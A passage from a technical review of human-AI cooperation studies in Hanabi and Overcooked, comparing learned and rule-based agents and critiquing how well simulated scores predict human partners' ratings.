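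Biswas and colleagues also trained agents with a reward for constructive interdependence in addition to the usual points. FCP, MEP and HSP all cooperated more by this measure and scored about the same as before. These results come from training with simulated partners. A trial with people would be needed to show whether the retrained agents respond to a human cook's offers and, if they do, whether the agents' ranking changes.

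## The 2021 Hanabi trial in which people preferred the rule-based partner

In the Overcooked trials, people's ratings mostly followed the scores, but the two diverged much more in a 2021 Hanabi trial by Siu and colleagues. Participants scored about equally well with a learned agent and a rule-based one, yet clearly preferred the rule-based one. The researchers had expected the learned agent to score higher and to be preferred, largely because it had played so well with other programs.

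### Why the researchers expected Other-Play to win

The team wanted the best available agent of each kind. Among rule-based programs, they chose SmartBot, which had the highest published self-play score, 23.0 out of 25. Among learned agents, they chose one trained with Other-Play, which held the cross-play record of 22.5.

That record comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three random starts each, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The average score was 22.07, or 22.49 without the agent that cooperated worst. Agents trained with the same learning algorithm in ordinary self-play scored 23.97 with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with one another. Part of the improvement came from an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether it can play or discard each of its cards. Adding only that task to self-play raised the agents' average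 with one another to 17.65.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game each with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. Cross-play had ranked the two agents in the same order, but only 1.5 points apart. The Other-Play agent's average with people was only slightly above the roughly 15 points that two older rule-based programs had averaged in larger human trials, so a tie between Other-Play and a good rule-based bot was more likely than the record suggested.

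Ross Allen, one of the 2021 researchers, explained the team's reasoning in an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of them worked. They thought that if agents could play so well with other agents they had never played with before, they should also play well with people who knew the game. The team expected people to prefer Other-Play because people generally like what helps them do well.

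The 22.5 points measure how well Other-Play agents work with one another. SmartBot had no equivalent score because any two copies of it follow the same rules. Siu and colleagues also found no published score for SmartBot with other kinds of partner, so the trial tested an expectation about one agent more than a complete simulated ranking. Their larger 2025 study later scored both agents with a mixed pool of Hanabi programs, where Other-Play averaged 16.4 points and SmartBot 10.4. Other-Play also had the higher self-play score, at 24.1, so a developer who relied on either measure would have picked it.

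All 12 agents in the cross-play record came from one team's code, which may have made it easier for them to cooperate. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this in Yokai, a newer cooperative game. They varied technical details of Other-Play training to imitate separate developers and kept the 11 versions that learned to play competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions 4.85, so sharing code gave practically no advantage. If the same holds in Hanabi, the record was a fair estimate of how well Other-Play agents from different developers would cooperate. It could still be a poor estimate of how well they would cooperate with people, who haven't trained with Other-Play.

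### Three games with each agent

The 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers balanced the order of the agents and didn't reveal which was which. Participants rated 12 statements after every game, filled in a workload questionnaire after each set of three, and answered eight questions comparing the two agents at the end. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer won another $50.

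Scores did not differ significantly between the agents in the regression analysis (p = 0.709). People improved with practice between their first and second sets of games (p = 0.009).

This result doesn't prove that the two agents were equally good. The ten largest gaps between a person's two three-game totals ranged from 17 to 57 points. If the gaps for all 29 people follow a bell curve centred near zero, their standard deviation is about 18 points, or 6 points per game. The average gap then has a standard error of about 1.1 points per game. The trial would have missed a true difference of 2 points per game about half the time, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as the 6.6 points in Hu and colleagues' trial.

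The p-value is also hard to interpret. The regression allowed the agent's effect to vary with experience, set and game number. Depending on how the researchers coded those factors, the test for "agent" may apply to the difference between agents at one particular combination of them instead of the average difference. Directly comparing each person's two totals would be clearer.

Some people scored far higher with one agent than with the other. Of the five people with the largest gaps, four scored higher with Other-Play, but the person with the largest gap scored 57 points more with SmartBot.

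### A clear preference for SmartBot

People favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions, and these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, better at Hanabi and better at understanding the game. Their answers to the eighth question, on mental workload, showed no clear difference.

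MIT Lincoln Laboratory's article reports that all 29 people clearly preferred SmartBot, but the paper claims only that people preferred it on average.

The even result on workload may hide two opposite reactions. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to cooperate with it, so a low workload rating isn't necessarily a good sign. Giving up may also have lowered some of Other-Play's scores.

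Individual players' answers are the best evidence that the preference didn't depend on points. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, and all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The player with the highest combined total also preferred SmartBot, but one step less strongly.

| Player | Self-rated experience (1 to 7) | Three-game total with Other-Play | Three-game total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot |
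|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 6 | 7 | 57 | 28 | Strongest possible |
| Participant 19 | 7 | 68 | 48 | Strongest possible |
| Participant 20 | 6 | 70 | 35 | Strongest possible |
| Participant 2 | 7 | 68 | 54 | One step below the strongest |

Each of these four people scored higher with the agent they liked less. Three of them played with SmartBot last, so they may have preferred it because it was fresh in their minds. But participant 19 played with it first and also preferred it.

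Across all games, the score had a correlation of only about 0.28 with players' agreement that the team was playing well, and it did not correlate significantly with their opinion of the agent's own play. Even a simulator that predicted every human-team score perfectly would therefore have revealed little about what these players thought of their partner.

### Experienced players were harsher

Siu and colleagues divided participants by self-rated experience. The 19 "experts" rated themselves 6 or 7 out of 7 and the 10 "novices" 5 or lower, so some novices probably knew the game quite well.

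Experts and novices gave SmartBot similar ratings, but experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did on five statements. These covered how well the team was playing, its teamwork, whether participants understood the agent's intentions, whether the agent understood theirs, and how comfortable they felt with it. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation for the team's play and more than one standard deviation for the other four. Novices rated the two agents about equally.

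These comparisons treat each person's three games as independent. In the worst case, if each person always gave an agent the same rating in all three games, there would be only 29 independent ratings. The four larger differences would still be significant, with p-values between about 0.002 and 0.007, but the difference for the team's play would be borderline, at about 0.05.

Which of two agents people rate higher can therefore depend on who takes part. Most of the 241 participants in the 2025 study had little Hanabi experience, which may help explain why the study calls the two agents' teamwork ratings "comparable".

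Siu and colleagues explain the experts' reaction with psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts make decisions. Experts recognize familiar kinds of situations and know from experience what to do, without having to reason everything out. They lose that advantage when a partner's moves fit no familiar pattern.

As further support, the paper reports that experience correlated significantly with score for SmartBot but not for Other-Play. This is weak evidence, because the correlations are 0.25 and 0.19, a difference that could easily be chance. The published p-value for SmartBot, 0.0023, also looks like a misprint, since a correlation of 0.25 over roughly 85 games gives about 0.02.

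The researchers were concerned about the experts' ratings because experts are often the first to use a new system at work. Ho Chit Siu gave the example of a guidance assistant for missile defence, whose users might have 25 years of experience.

### Why Other-Play was hard to work with

Players complained that Other-Play ignored their hints and gave bad ones. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". According to the laboratory's article, another player found SmartBot dumb but workable, while Other-Play seemed to know the rules but not to play as part of a team.

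Siu and colleagues trace these complaints to Other-Play's training, which works best if the partner has also trained in the same way to cooperate with strangers. Regular human players, by contrast, often agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards, so they expect a partner to share their conventions or learn them.

Other-Play also doesn't remove every private convention. Relabelling the colours stops an agent from giving red a different meaning from blue, but a rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" works whatever the labels. Hu and colleagues found this rule in one of their agents. Siu and colleagues mention others that used colour hints to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. A person could discover such a rule only by watching many games.

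Less peculiar habits can cause trouble too. Hu and colleagues noticed that an Other-Play agent trained without the extra prediction task tended to point out a card's colour to tell its partner to keep the card. They thought people would find this easy to understand, although experienced players don't usually do it. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* reports that agents trained with Other-Play point out a card's rank to mean "play it", and the partner often plays the card without knowing its colour. If a person named a card's colour to get it played, an agent with these habits might keep the card instead.

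This explanation fits the survey answers, since people rated Other-Play lower on how well it understood them and how well they understood it. But the evidence consists of comments and ratings, and the researchers didn't test whether people who knew the agent's conventions would like it more.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) shows how much conventions can affect scores when programs play together. It paired agents with a bot that follows a published set of human conventions. A level 4 Off-Belief Learning agent averaged 5.19 points with this bot, and a policy generated by the language model Claude Fable averaged 14.87. With a description of the conventions, Claude Fable's average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scored with a copy of itself. But the Off-Belief Learning agent and Claude Fable scored about the same as each other with two of Dizdarević and colleagues'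 test bots. Two simulated partners that both represent human play can therefore lead to very different comparisons of the same agents.

Allen suggested that people might accept strange moves if the agent could explain them afterwards. He expected this to change the ratings completely, even if the agent played exactly as before. If he is right, a simulated score alone can't predict the ratings, because explaining moves to people wouldn't change the agent's score with any simulated partner.

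### A scale for perceived cooperativity

Siu and colleagues adapted most of their questions from earlier research on human-robot teamwork and analysed each answer separately. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires that each combine several answers into one rating. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how capable and cooperative a partner seemed during a task. The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the person felt part of a team.

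The first scale is based on a theory of joint activity that lists eight qualities of a good partner, such as making its intentions clear, being reliable and responding to guidance. Attig and colleagues turned these qualities into 15 statements that begin "I had the feeling that", including that the agent was dependable and that it could incorporate information the person shared. People rate each statement from 1 to 6. A second version replaces "the agent" with "the person" so that people can rate human partners too.

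To validate the scale, the researchers collected ratings from 409 people in three studies: 94 students who played Hanabi, 182 people who checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, and 133 electric-car drivers who rated a trip planner. They removed one statement, about whether the partner realized that the two had different approaches, because answers to it had little connection with answers to the rest. The remaining 14 varied together closely enough to treat as measures of a single quality, although this model fitted poorly for one version of the chatbot. Their internal consistency ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. Internal consistency measures how well the statements agree with one another, so these results don't establish that a new group of people would rank the partners in the same order.

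The researchers also checked the scale against related questionnaires. Its average correlation was 0.74 with perceived competence, 0.66 with trustworthiness and 0.57 with warmth. The high correlation with competence suggests that much of the rating reflects how well the partner seemed to play.

In the Hanabi study, each student played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a reinforcement-learning agent called Rainbow. The researchers predicted that people would rate the human partner highest and Rainbow lowest, and ratings on both scales followed this order.

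| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Another person | Rule-based agent | Reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Partner was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Partner was predictable | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Partner could incorporate information I shared | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| My own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

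Students rated Rainbow about 1.2 standard deviations below Piers in perceived cooperativity, and Piers only 0.23 below the human partner. After the games but before the ratings, the researchers told students whether their partner had been a person or a program. This could have raised the human partner's rating and so explain part of its small lead over Piers. It shouldn't have affected the comparison between Piers and Rainbow, since both were programs.

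Piers came close to a human partner in these ratings, though it isn't an especially strong player. In Siu and colleagues' survey of published results, it scores 17.3 points in self-play, well below SmartBot's 23.0. The students rated their own contribution almost the same with all three partners, so they apparently didn't blame themselves when cooperation with Rainbow went badly.

Attig and colleagues don't report game scores, so it is unclear whether people would still have preferred Piers if they had scored equally well with both agents. Rainbow's low rating may reflect bad play. It had trained only with Piers, and earlier research had found that agents trained with a single partner make more mistakes and lose more games with others. The low rating is therefore weak evidence against learned agents in general. In the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, people rated some learned agents above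 the rule-based ones.

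## The 2025 Hanabi study of which simulated scores predict human ratings

The 2021 trial showed that people can clearly prefer one of two agents with similar scores, but two agents are too few to show what the preference depends on. In their 2025 study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu and colleagues measured many properties of Hanabi agents without involving people. They also had people play with some of the agents and rate them, and looked for properties that predicted the ratings.

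### Eight agents and 241 people

In the simulated part, every pairing of agents in a large pool played 125 games, so the simulated scores are quite precise. Even if single games had a standard deviation of 8 points, the average for one pairing would have a standard error of only 0.7, and an agent's average over many partners would have an even smaller one.

For the human part of the study, the researchers chose eight agents. The 241 participants each played with two of them and rated each as a teammate. The eight included both SmartBot and a bot that picks its moves at random, along with learned agents from three families: Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and Any-Play. Any-Play trains an agent with a partner that can adopt many styles, so that the agent learns to cope with all of them.

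If the researchers divided people evenly, each agent received about 60 of the 482 ratings. An average of 60 ratings has a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations, so two agents have to differ by roughly 0.4 standard deviations before their order is reasonably certain. Comparing each person's two ratings removes the effect of generous and harsh raters, but eight agents make 28 pairs, so only eight or nine people would have played with any particular pair.

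### Measures that need no people

The first group of measures consists of scores: self-play, cross-play within a training method and cross-play across methods.

A second group comes from information theory. Entropy measures how varied an agent's moves are. If p is the share of moves of each type,

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p.

An agent that always makes the same type of move has an entropy of 0. One that gives hints half the time, plays a quarter of the time and discards a quarter of the time has an entropy of 1.5 bits. More variety can't always be better, since an agent that chooses uniformly at random among all moves has the highest possible entropy.

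Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move. It is the mutual information between the two moves, which is the entropy of the second minus the entropy that remains once the first is known. Suppose a player gives a hint on half its turns. If the partner plays a card after every hint and never otherwise, the value is 1 bit. If the partner plays a card after 80% of hints and 20% of other moves, it is 0.28 bits, and if the partner ignores hints, it is 0. A high value doesn't guarantee that people could follow the agent, because two copies of an agent that share a private code also respond to each other reliably.

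The third group counts plainly good and bad moves. The bad moves, which the researchers call dominated, lose a life or discard a card that the team could have played. A good move is, for example, playing a card that the player knows will score. These counts require some knowledge of Hanabi but no model of how people play it.

### Correlations with the teamwork rating

The random bot makes a large difference to nearly every result, so the correlations are best read with and without it.

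| Measure | Correlation with all eight agents | Without the random bot |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Discarding a playable card | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Cross-play score across methods | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Human-team score | 0.350 | 0.203 |

The self-play score explains 20% of the variance in ratings across all eight agents, but less than 3% when the random bot is excluded. Without that bot, cross-play across methods explains practically none. Most of the apparent success of both scores therefore comes from predicting that people dislike a partner that moves at random, which developers could expect without running a simulation.

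Siu and colleagues conclude that the human-team score is "less predictive of human preferences" than measures of action diversity, strategic dominance and ability to team with other AI. This claim is much weaker when the random bot is left out. The human-team score then has a higher correlation than the self-play score or cross-play across methods, and about the same correlation as the discard measure. Instantaneous coordination is the only one of the five measures in the table that still has a clearly higher correlation.

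Even that lead should be discounted somewhat, because the figures for instantaneous coordination come from fitting a curve. A curve always fits at least as well as a straight line because it has an extra parameter to adjust. This advantage is largest when there are few distinct values to fit, and here there are only eight. A curve can also change direction, so the coefficient alone doesn't show that people prefer more responsive agents.

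Small differences between coefficients are also weak evidence, because the paper reports the coefficient for one of the entropy measures as 0.233 in a table and 0.322 in the appendix.

### Off-Belief agents and the cross-play leaders

Variants of Other-Play and Any-Play scored best in cross-play across methods, but people rated them low. Off-Belief agents scored best in self-play and were among the agents people rated highest. A developer would therefore have picked an agent people liked more by using self-play scores instead of cross-play scores.

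This is close to the reverse of what the field expects, since researchers introduced cross-play because self-play rewards private conventions. But the result doesn't show that self-play is a good predictor in general. Other-Play averaged 24.1 out of 25 points with its own copies, so the Off-Belief agents can't have led by more than 0.9 points. The result also depends on which agents were tested, and self-play would have looked like a much worse predictor if the eight had included more agents like the ordinary self-play agent that did so badly with people in the 2020 Other-Play trial.

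The make-up of the pool may have favoured the cross-play leaders. For example, an agent that scores 20 with six partners that resemble it and 8 with four that don't averages 15.2, which beats a rival that scores 14 with everyone. If the six similar partners count as one, the first agent's average falls to 10.4 and the rival wins. A pool built from existing agents can easily contain several variants of one approach, but human partners aren't variants of any agent in the pool. Reporting the average separately for each family of partners would show whether similar partners explain the high rank of Other-Play and Any-Play.

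The Off-Belief agents' popularity was less surprising given an earlier result. In the paper that introduced them, Hu and colleagues found that these agents cooperated better with an imitation of human play than agents trained with earlier methods did. The researchers also proved that, for a given base policy and a fixed amount of randomness in choosing moves, training has exactly one solution, so separate runs should in principle arrive at the same way of playing. Other-Play offers no such guarantee. Having a single solution prevents arbitrary habits that depend on an accident of one training run, although people may still not find the resulting play natural.

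Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, describe in more detail how Off-Belief agents play. For every card played, they calculate the chance that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. For example, if the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three of them would fit on the stacks, the literal chance of failure is 5/8. If players fail much less often than these calculations predict, the partner's choice of hints must have carried information beyond their literal content, provided that the deck was shuffled fairly and the players used no information from outside the game.

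| Players | Literal chance of failure | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief level 1 with its copy | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Off-Belief level 2 with its copy | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| Off-Belief level 3 with its copy | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| Off-Belief level 4 with its copy | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| Off-Belief level 5 with its copy | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Pairs of people on a Hanabi website | 31.4% | 5.3% |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier, yet they lose fewer lives. People show the same pattern more strongly. A person who hints at a card to get it played will be more satisfied with a partner that acts on the hint than with one that waits until it is certain. This may help explain the ratings, but the agents in this table played with copies of themselves, not people, and an agent with a private code could produce similar numbers.

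### 482 ratings of only eight agents

Sixty ratings give a fair idea of how much people like a particular agent. But the study is weak evidence on whether self-play predicts ratings, because each agent counts as one data point and there are only eight, or seven without the random bot. More ratings of the same agents would not add data points.

Moulton (1990), in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*, warned economists about the same mistake, using the example of regressions that explain individual workers' wages by features of their state. Workers in the same state have much else in common, so treating them as independent makes the standard errors "seriously biased downward". Agents in the Hanabi study correspond to states in this example. Everyone who rated a given agent has the same self-play score in the data and also encountered the same hints,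 habits and mistakes.

The usual correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of ratings per agent and ρ is the share of the unexplained variance that lies between agents. For the self-play score without the random bot, treating about 420 ratings as independent gives a t-value of 3.5 and a p-value of about 0.0005. The published correlations imply a ρ of at least about 0.07. With 60 ratings per agent, the variance is then about five times as large, the t-value falls to about 1.5, and the result is no longer significant.

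Correlations with individual ratings also understate how well a measure orders the agents, as the earlier example of a perfect simulator with noisy raters showed. The published correlations can be roughly converted to agent-level correlations, which use each agent's average rating. A measure with one value per agent can only predict differences between agents, so its correlation with individual ratings equals its agent-level correlation multiplied by the square root of the share of rating variance that lies between agents. This factor is the same for every such measure, and no such measure's correlation with individual ratings can exceed it, even if a curve is fitted instead of a line. Instantaneous coordination reached 0.517, so the factor must be at least 0.517, or 0.332 without the random bot. Dividing the other measures' correlations by these values gives the highest agent-level correlation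 each could have.

| Measure | Highest possible agent-level correlation, all eight | Without the random bot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Discarding a playable card | −0.86 | −0.60 |
| Cross-play score across methods | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Needed for significance at 5% | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The self-play and discard measures may order all eight agents quite well, but among the seven that were trying to play Hanabi, none of the three measures correlates significantly with human ratings. The study therefore can't show that the measures would predict ratings of a new agent. They may still be useful, because seven agents are too few to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.5.

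Searching through many measures makes a chance correlation more likely. With eight agents, ten unrelated measures would have a 40% chance of producing at least one agent-level correlation above 0.71 or below -0.71. Instantaneous coordination ranked first among more than ten measures, so it needs to be tested on new agents before anyone uses it to choose between designs.

### Team scores and agent averages

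The analysis treated the human-team score differently from the other measures. Each agent's self-play score is an average over many games, and it is the same for everyone who rated that agent. The human-team score is noisier because it comes only from the games each person played before giving the rating.

The noise puts the human-team score at a disadvantage in predicting ratings. Even if the agents' average scores with people predicted their average ratings perfectly, single scores and ratings would correlate at only 0.35, assuming that luck moved them independently, that differences between agents made up 46% of the variance in scores, and that the factor from the previous calculation was 0.517. The published correlation is 0.350, so it is compatible with average human-team scores that rank the agents exactly as the average ratings do.

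Other features of the design raise the correlation. A lucky deal can raise both the team's score and the player's opinion of the agent, and strong players may score higher and give higher ratings whichever agent they play with. Neither effect helps a developer decide which agent people will like. Because the biases are in opposite directions, comparing 0.350 with 0.447 doesn't show whether scores with people or scores with other programs better predict people's preferences.

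The comparison would be fairer if each agent had one average human-team score and one average rating. Taking the scores from half of the participants and the ratings from the other half would prevent the same lucky games or generous players from affecting both averages. The human-team score would then be tested in the same way as the other scores, though still on only eight agents.

The agents' results suggest that, in part of that comparison, human-team scores would predict the ratings better than cross-play across methods. The Off-Belief agents scored higher with people than the Other-Play and Any-Play agents did, and people also rated them higher. Cross-play across methods put these families in the opposite order, which was the most striking disagreement in the study.

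The low correlation of 0.350 may not support the 2021 trial's suggestion that score and liking are largely separate. Noisy scores would produce a low correlation across individual teams even if the two were related, and the agents people liked most in 2025 also scored well when playing with people.

### Plainly bad moves

The discard measure offers a simple, appealing explanation. A player may point out a playable card and then watch the agent throw it away, much as a participant in the 2021 trial complained. The discard loses the team a point it could have scored and may also convince the player that hints are useless.

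Siu and colleagues gave players a "questionable move" button so they could object to particular moves during the game. A rating covers whole games and can easily reflect the final score or the last few turns, whereas a button press applies to one decision. Researchers can therefore check whether players object to the same moves that a program would count as plainly bad. The two sets of moves may differ because a press records what the player thought, and a beginner may question a sound move or miss a poor one. An agent's hint may also look absurd to a person even if its usual partners would understand it perfectly. Because the button needs a human player, it can help researchers check a simulated measure but can't replace one.

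Attig and colleagues say the 2025 study demonstrated that people judge agents more negatively if they make dominated moves. They used this as one reason to expect low ratings for their reinforcement-learning agent, Rainbow, and the students did rate it far below the rule-based Piers. "Demonstrated" is too strong, because the random bot accounts for much of the correlation, and agents that make more bad moves probably also differ in other ways, such as how clearly they hint. Rainbow and Piers differ in many ways too, so the gap between their ratings may not be due to dominated moves.

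An agent can also avoid bad moves and still be a poor partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 earlier games in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two agents, Full and Intentional, chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do next. The third, Outer, didn't do this, and it almost never played a card unless the card was certain to fit, so its own plays almost never failed. Yet people playing with Outer failed on 34.4% of their plays, compared with 14.4% for those playing with Full. The gap was larger straight after a hint, when 30.8% of people's plays failed with Outer and 7.6% with Full.

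Full's own plays failed 15.4% of the time, so a count of failed plays would have ranked it well below Outer. But Outer hurt its teams' scores through its hints, which led people to make bad plays. Its hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other agents' hints did, but only 43.5% of the cards they pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full. Teams averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional, counting a game as zero if the team lost all its lives. The data from these games include no ratings of the agents' teamwork, so they show only that an agent can avoid bad plays and still score poorly with people. Fukushima and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how people's own plays turn out with an agent, which no test between programs can measure directly.

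An experiment could separate the effect of bad moves on people's ratings from the effect of whatever tends to accompany them. Researchers could take one learned agent and make a second version with a filter: whenever the agent is about to discard a card it knows to be playable, the filter makes it play the card instead. The two versions would give the same hints and otherwise have the same habits. If people rated the filtered version higher, even in games where the two scored the same, the bad moves themselves would account for at least part of the dislike.

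## Hanabi partners cloned from records of human games

The simulated scores in the 2025 ratings study came from pairing Hanabi agents with copies of themselves and with other agents. Researchers can also clone human players from the hundreds of thousands of game records that websites keep, and two projects have done this on a large scale. In one, researchers tested two agents with people but never scored both with the same clone. In the other, they scored nine agents with the same clones but not with people. Neither project therefore allows a full check of a simulated ranking against a human one.

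### Two agents trained with clones

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, obtained about 240,000 two-player games, unfiltered by score, from the online board game site BoardGameArena. A clone trained on 235,000 of these games predicted 63.6% of people's moves in games it had not seen. It averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself, compared with 15.88 for people in the training games, partly because it always made the move it predicted as most likely and so avoided many of people's occasional mistakes.

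The researchers then trained an agent as a best response to this clone, and the pair averaged 23.19 points. They suspected that this agent had learned tricks that worked only with the clone, and they knew that clones tend to play worse than good human players. To avoid both problems, they built a second agent, piKL3, in three steps.

1. They created stronger partners that still played like people. A search program estimated the final score Q that each move would lead to, and weighted the moves by (clone's probability of the move) × exp(Q/λ). Suppose the clone plays a card 90% of the time and gives a hint 10% of the time, but the hint is worth 2 points more. With λ = 10, the hint's share rises only to 12%, and with λ = 1 it rises to 45%. A range of λ values therefore produced players of different strengths, and the researchers trained a new imitation model on 250,000 of their games.
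2. They trained a best response to this model but penalized moves that the original clone considered unlikely. A move to which the clone gave a probability of 0.1% had to promise about 0.6 points more than one to which it gave 50%.
3. During real games, the agent looked ahead before each move to catch serious mistakes in situations it had not met in training.

After the second step, the agent averaged between 22.99 and 23.34 points with its own simulated partners. That is about the same as the first agent's 23.19, but the two agents played with different partners, so their scores can't be used to rank them.

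### The trial with 56 testers

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, BoardGameArena, social media and two Hanabi chat groups. Each tester played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. All players had random usernames, and the agents paused longer before less certain moves, which helped hide that the agents were programs. A team that lost all three lives scored 0.

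| Testers, by their own description | Number | With a human expert | With the best response to the clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediates | 23 | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

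The standard errors, given after the ± signs, are too large to tell from this trial which agent is better. PiKL3's overall lead of 0.45 points amounts to 25 points over 56 games, and most of that comes from one game. Judging by the published standard error, the two newcomers scored 0 and 20 with piKL3. Without the newcomers, the averages are 17.35 for the best response and 17.44 for piKL3.

The researchers expected piKL3 to do better with experts, so they ran a second experiment in which experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 21.21 ± 0.59 points over 111 games with the best response and 22.23 ± 0.52 over 113 games with piKL3. They got perfect scores in 22.5% of games with the best response and 31.9% of games with piKL3.

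The published p-values are 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games. Both match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The standard errors also seem to treat games as independent, although as few as a dozen experts could have played all of them. PiKL3 may well be the better partner for experts, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

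### How much of the drop comes from exploiting the clone

A best-response agent trains with a partner that never changes, so reinforcement learning rewards any move that gets this partner to act well, for whatever reason. Suppose people rarely point out a 4 early in the game, and the clone happens to respond to this unfamiliar hint by playing its oldest card. The agent could learn to use the hint to get that card played, but a human partner wouldn't understand the signal. This would raise the agent's score with the clone and probably lower its score with people.

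The first agent's average fell from 23.19 with the clone to 16.73 with people, a drop of about five standard errors. Exploitation of the clone explains at most part of this drop, because the clone was a more reliable player than the average person in its training data, and the testers included beginners, who lose more games outright. A good agent can also beat the clone's own 19.72 without exploiting it, by choosing better hints.

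The researchers gave piKL3 a penalty for unusual moves to keep it from exploiting a simulated partner's quirks, yet it also averaged about 6 points less with people than with its simulated partners. Either most of the drop had other causes, or the penalty did little to prevent exploitation. A cleaner test would score both agents with a third clone, trained on different games. An agent that depended on the first clone's quirks should lose more points than the other agent.

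*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a best response with much less room to exploit its partner. Kantack's agent, Cyclone, judges each possible move on 12 factors, such as the chance that the move plays a playable card, and its strategy consists mainly of the weights on those factors. Kantack first tuned the weights to match 376 of his own decisions in Hanabi. He kept this version as a clone of himself, then tuned a second version to score as highly as possible with the clone.

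The second version learned to discard more often than the clone, probably because it was better at judging which cards the team could spare. It also put over six times as much weight on getting its partner to play a playable card. Both habits would help many human partners. In a 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, this version beat six other agents, averaging 16.5 points with 21 human partners. A clone of one person can therefore be a useful training partner, at least for an agent too simple to learn many of the clone's quirks.

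### The testers' skill changed the order

In the trial by Hu and colleagues, the 42 testers below expert level averaged 16.7 points with the best response, 16.5 with piKL3 and 11.7 with a human expert. The order was reversed for the 14 experts, who averaged 23.1 with a human expert, 19.3 with piKL3 and 16.9 with the best response.

Part of this reversal is well supported. Compared with the best response, a human expert was about 5 points worse as a partner for the other testers but 6 points better for fellow experts. This 11-point swing is more than three standard errors. The swing between the two AI agents is under 3 points and could easily be chance.

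Experts do well together because they follow a few widely known sets of conventions and quickly recognize which one a partner is using. A beginner doesn't know these conventions and may misread an expert's hints. The researchers also note that experts tend to play on sites other than BoardGameArena, so the clone was trained on relatively little expert play.

Even a perfect clone of the average BoardGameArena player would therefore be the wrong test for an agent meant to play with experts. Differences in skill can also affect comparisons between human trials. Kantack called Cyclone's 16.5 points a record, just above the 15.8 reported for Other-Play with members of a board game club, but the two trials used different groups of people, who may have differed in skill.

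### How the Challenge made its proxies

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge took its games from hanab.live, a site whose regular players publish and teach a shared system called the H-group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. They made two proxies for each player count, using different network designs.

Each proxy began as a clone trained on records of human games. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones did so in 66% and 76%. One mistake could lead a clone into a situation that was rare in the human records, where it was likely to make another mistake.

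To fix this, the researchers continued training by self-play with a penalty for leaving the clone's behaviour. The quantity that training minimizes is

(1 − λ) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ × Σ p × log(p/q),

where p is the clone's probability for a move, q is the proxy's, and the sum runs over all moves. Suppose the clone chooses between two moves with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the proxy changes this to 50% each, the sum is 0.19. If the proxy almost abandons the more common move, giving it only 1%, the sum is 3.2. The proxy can thus change the clone's habits a little but pays heavily for dropping them.

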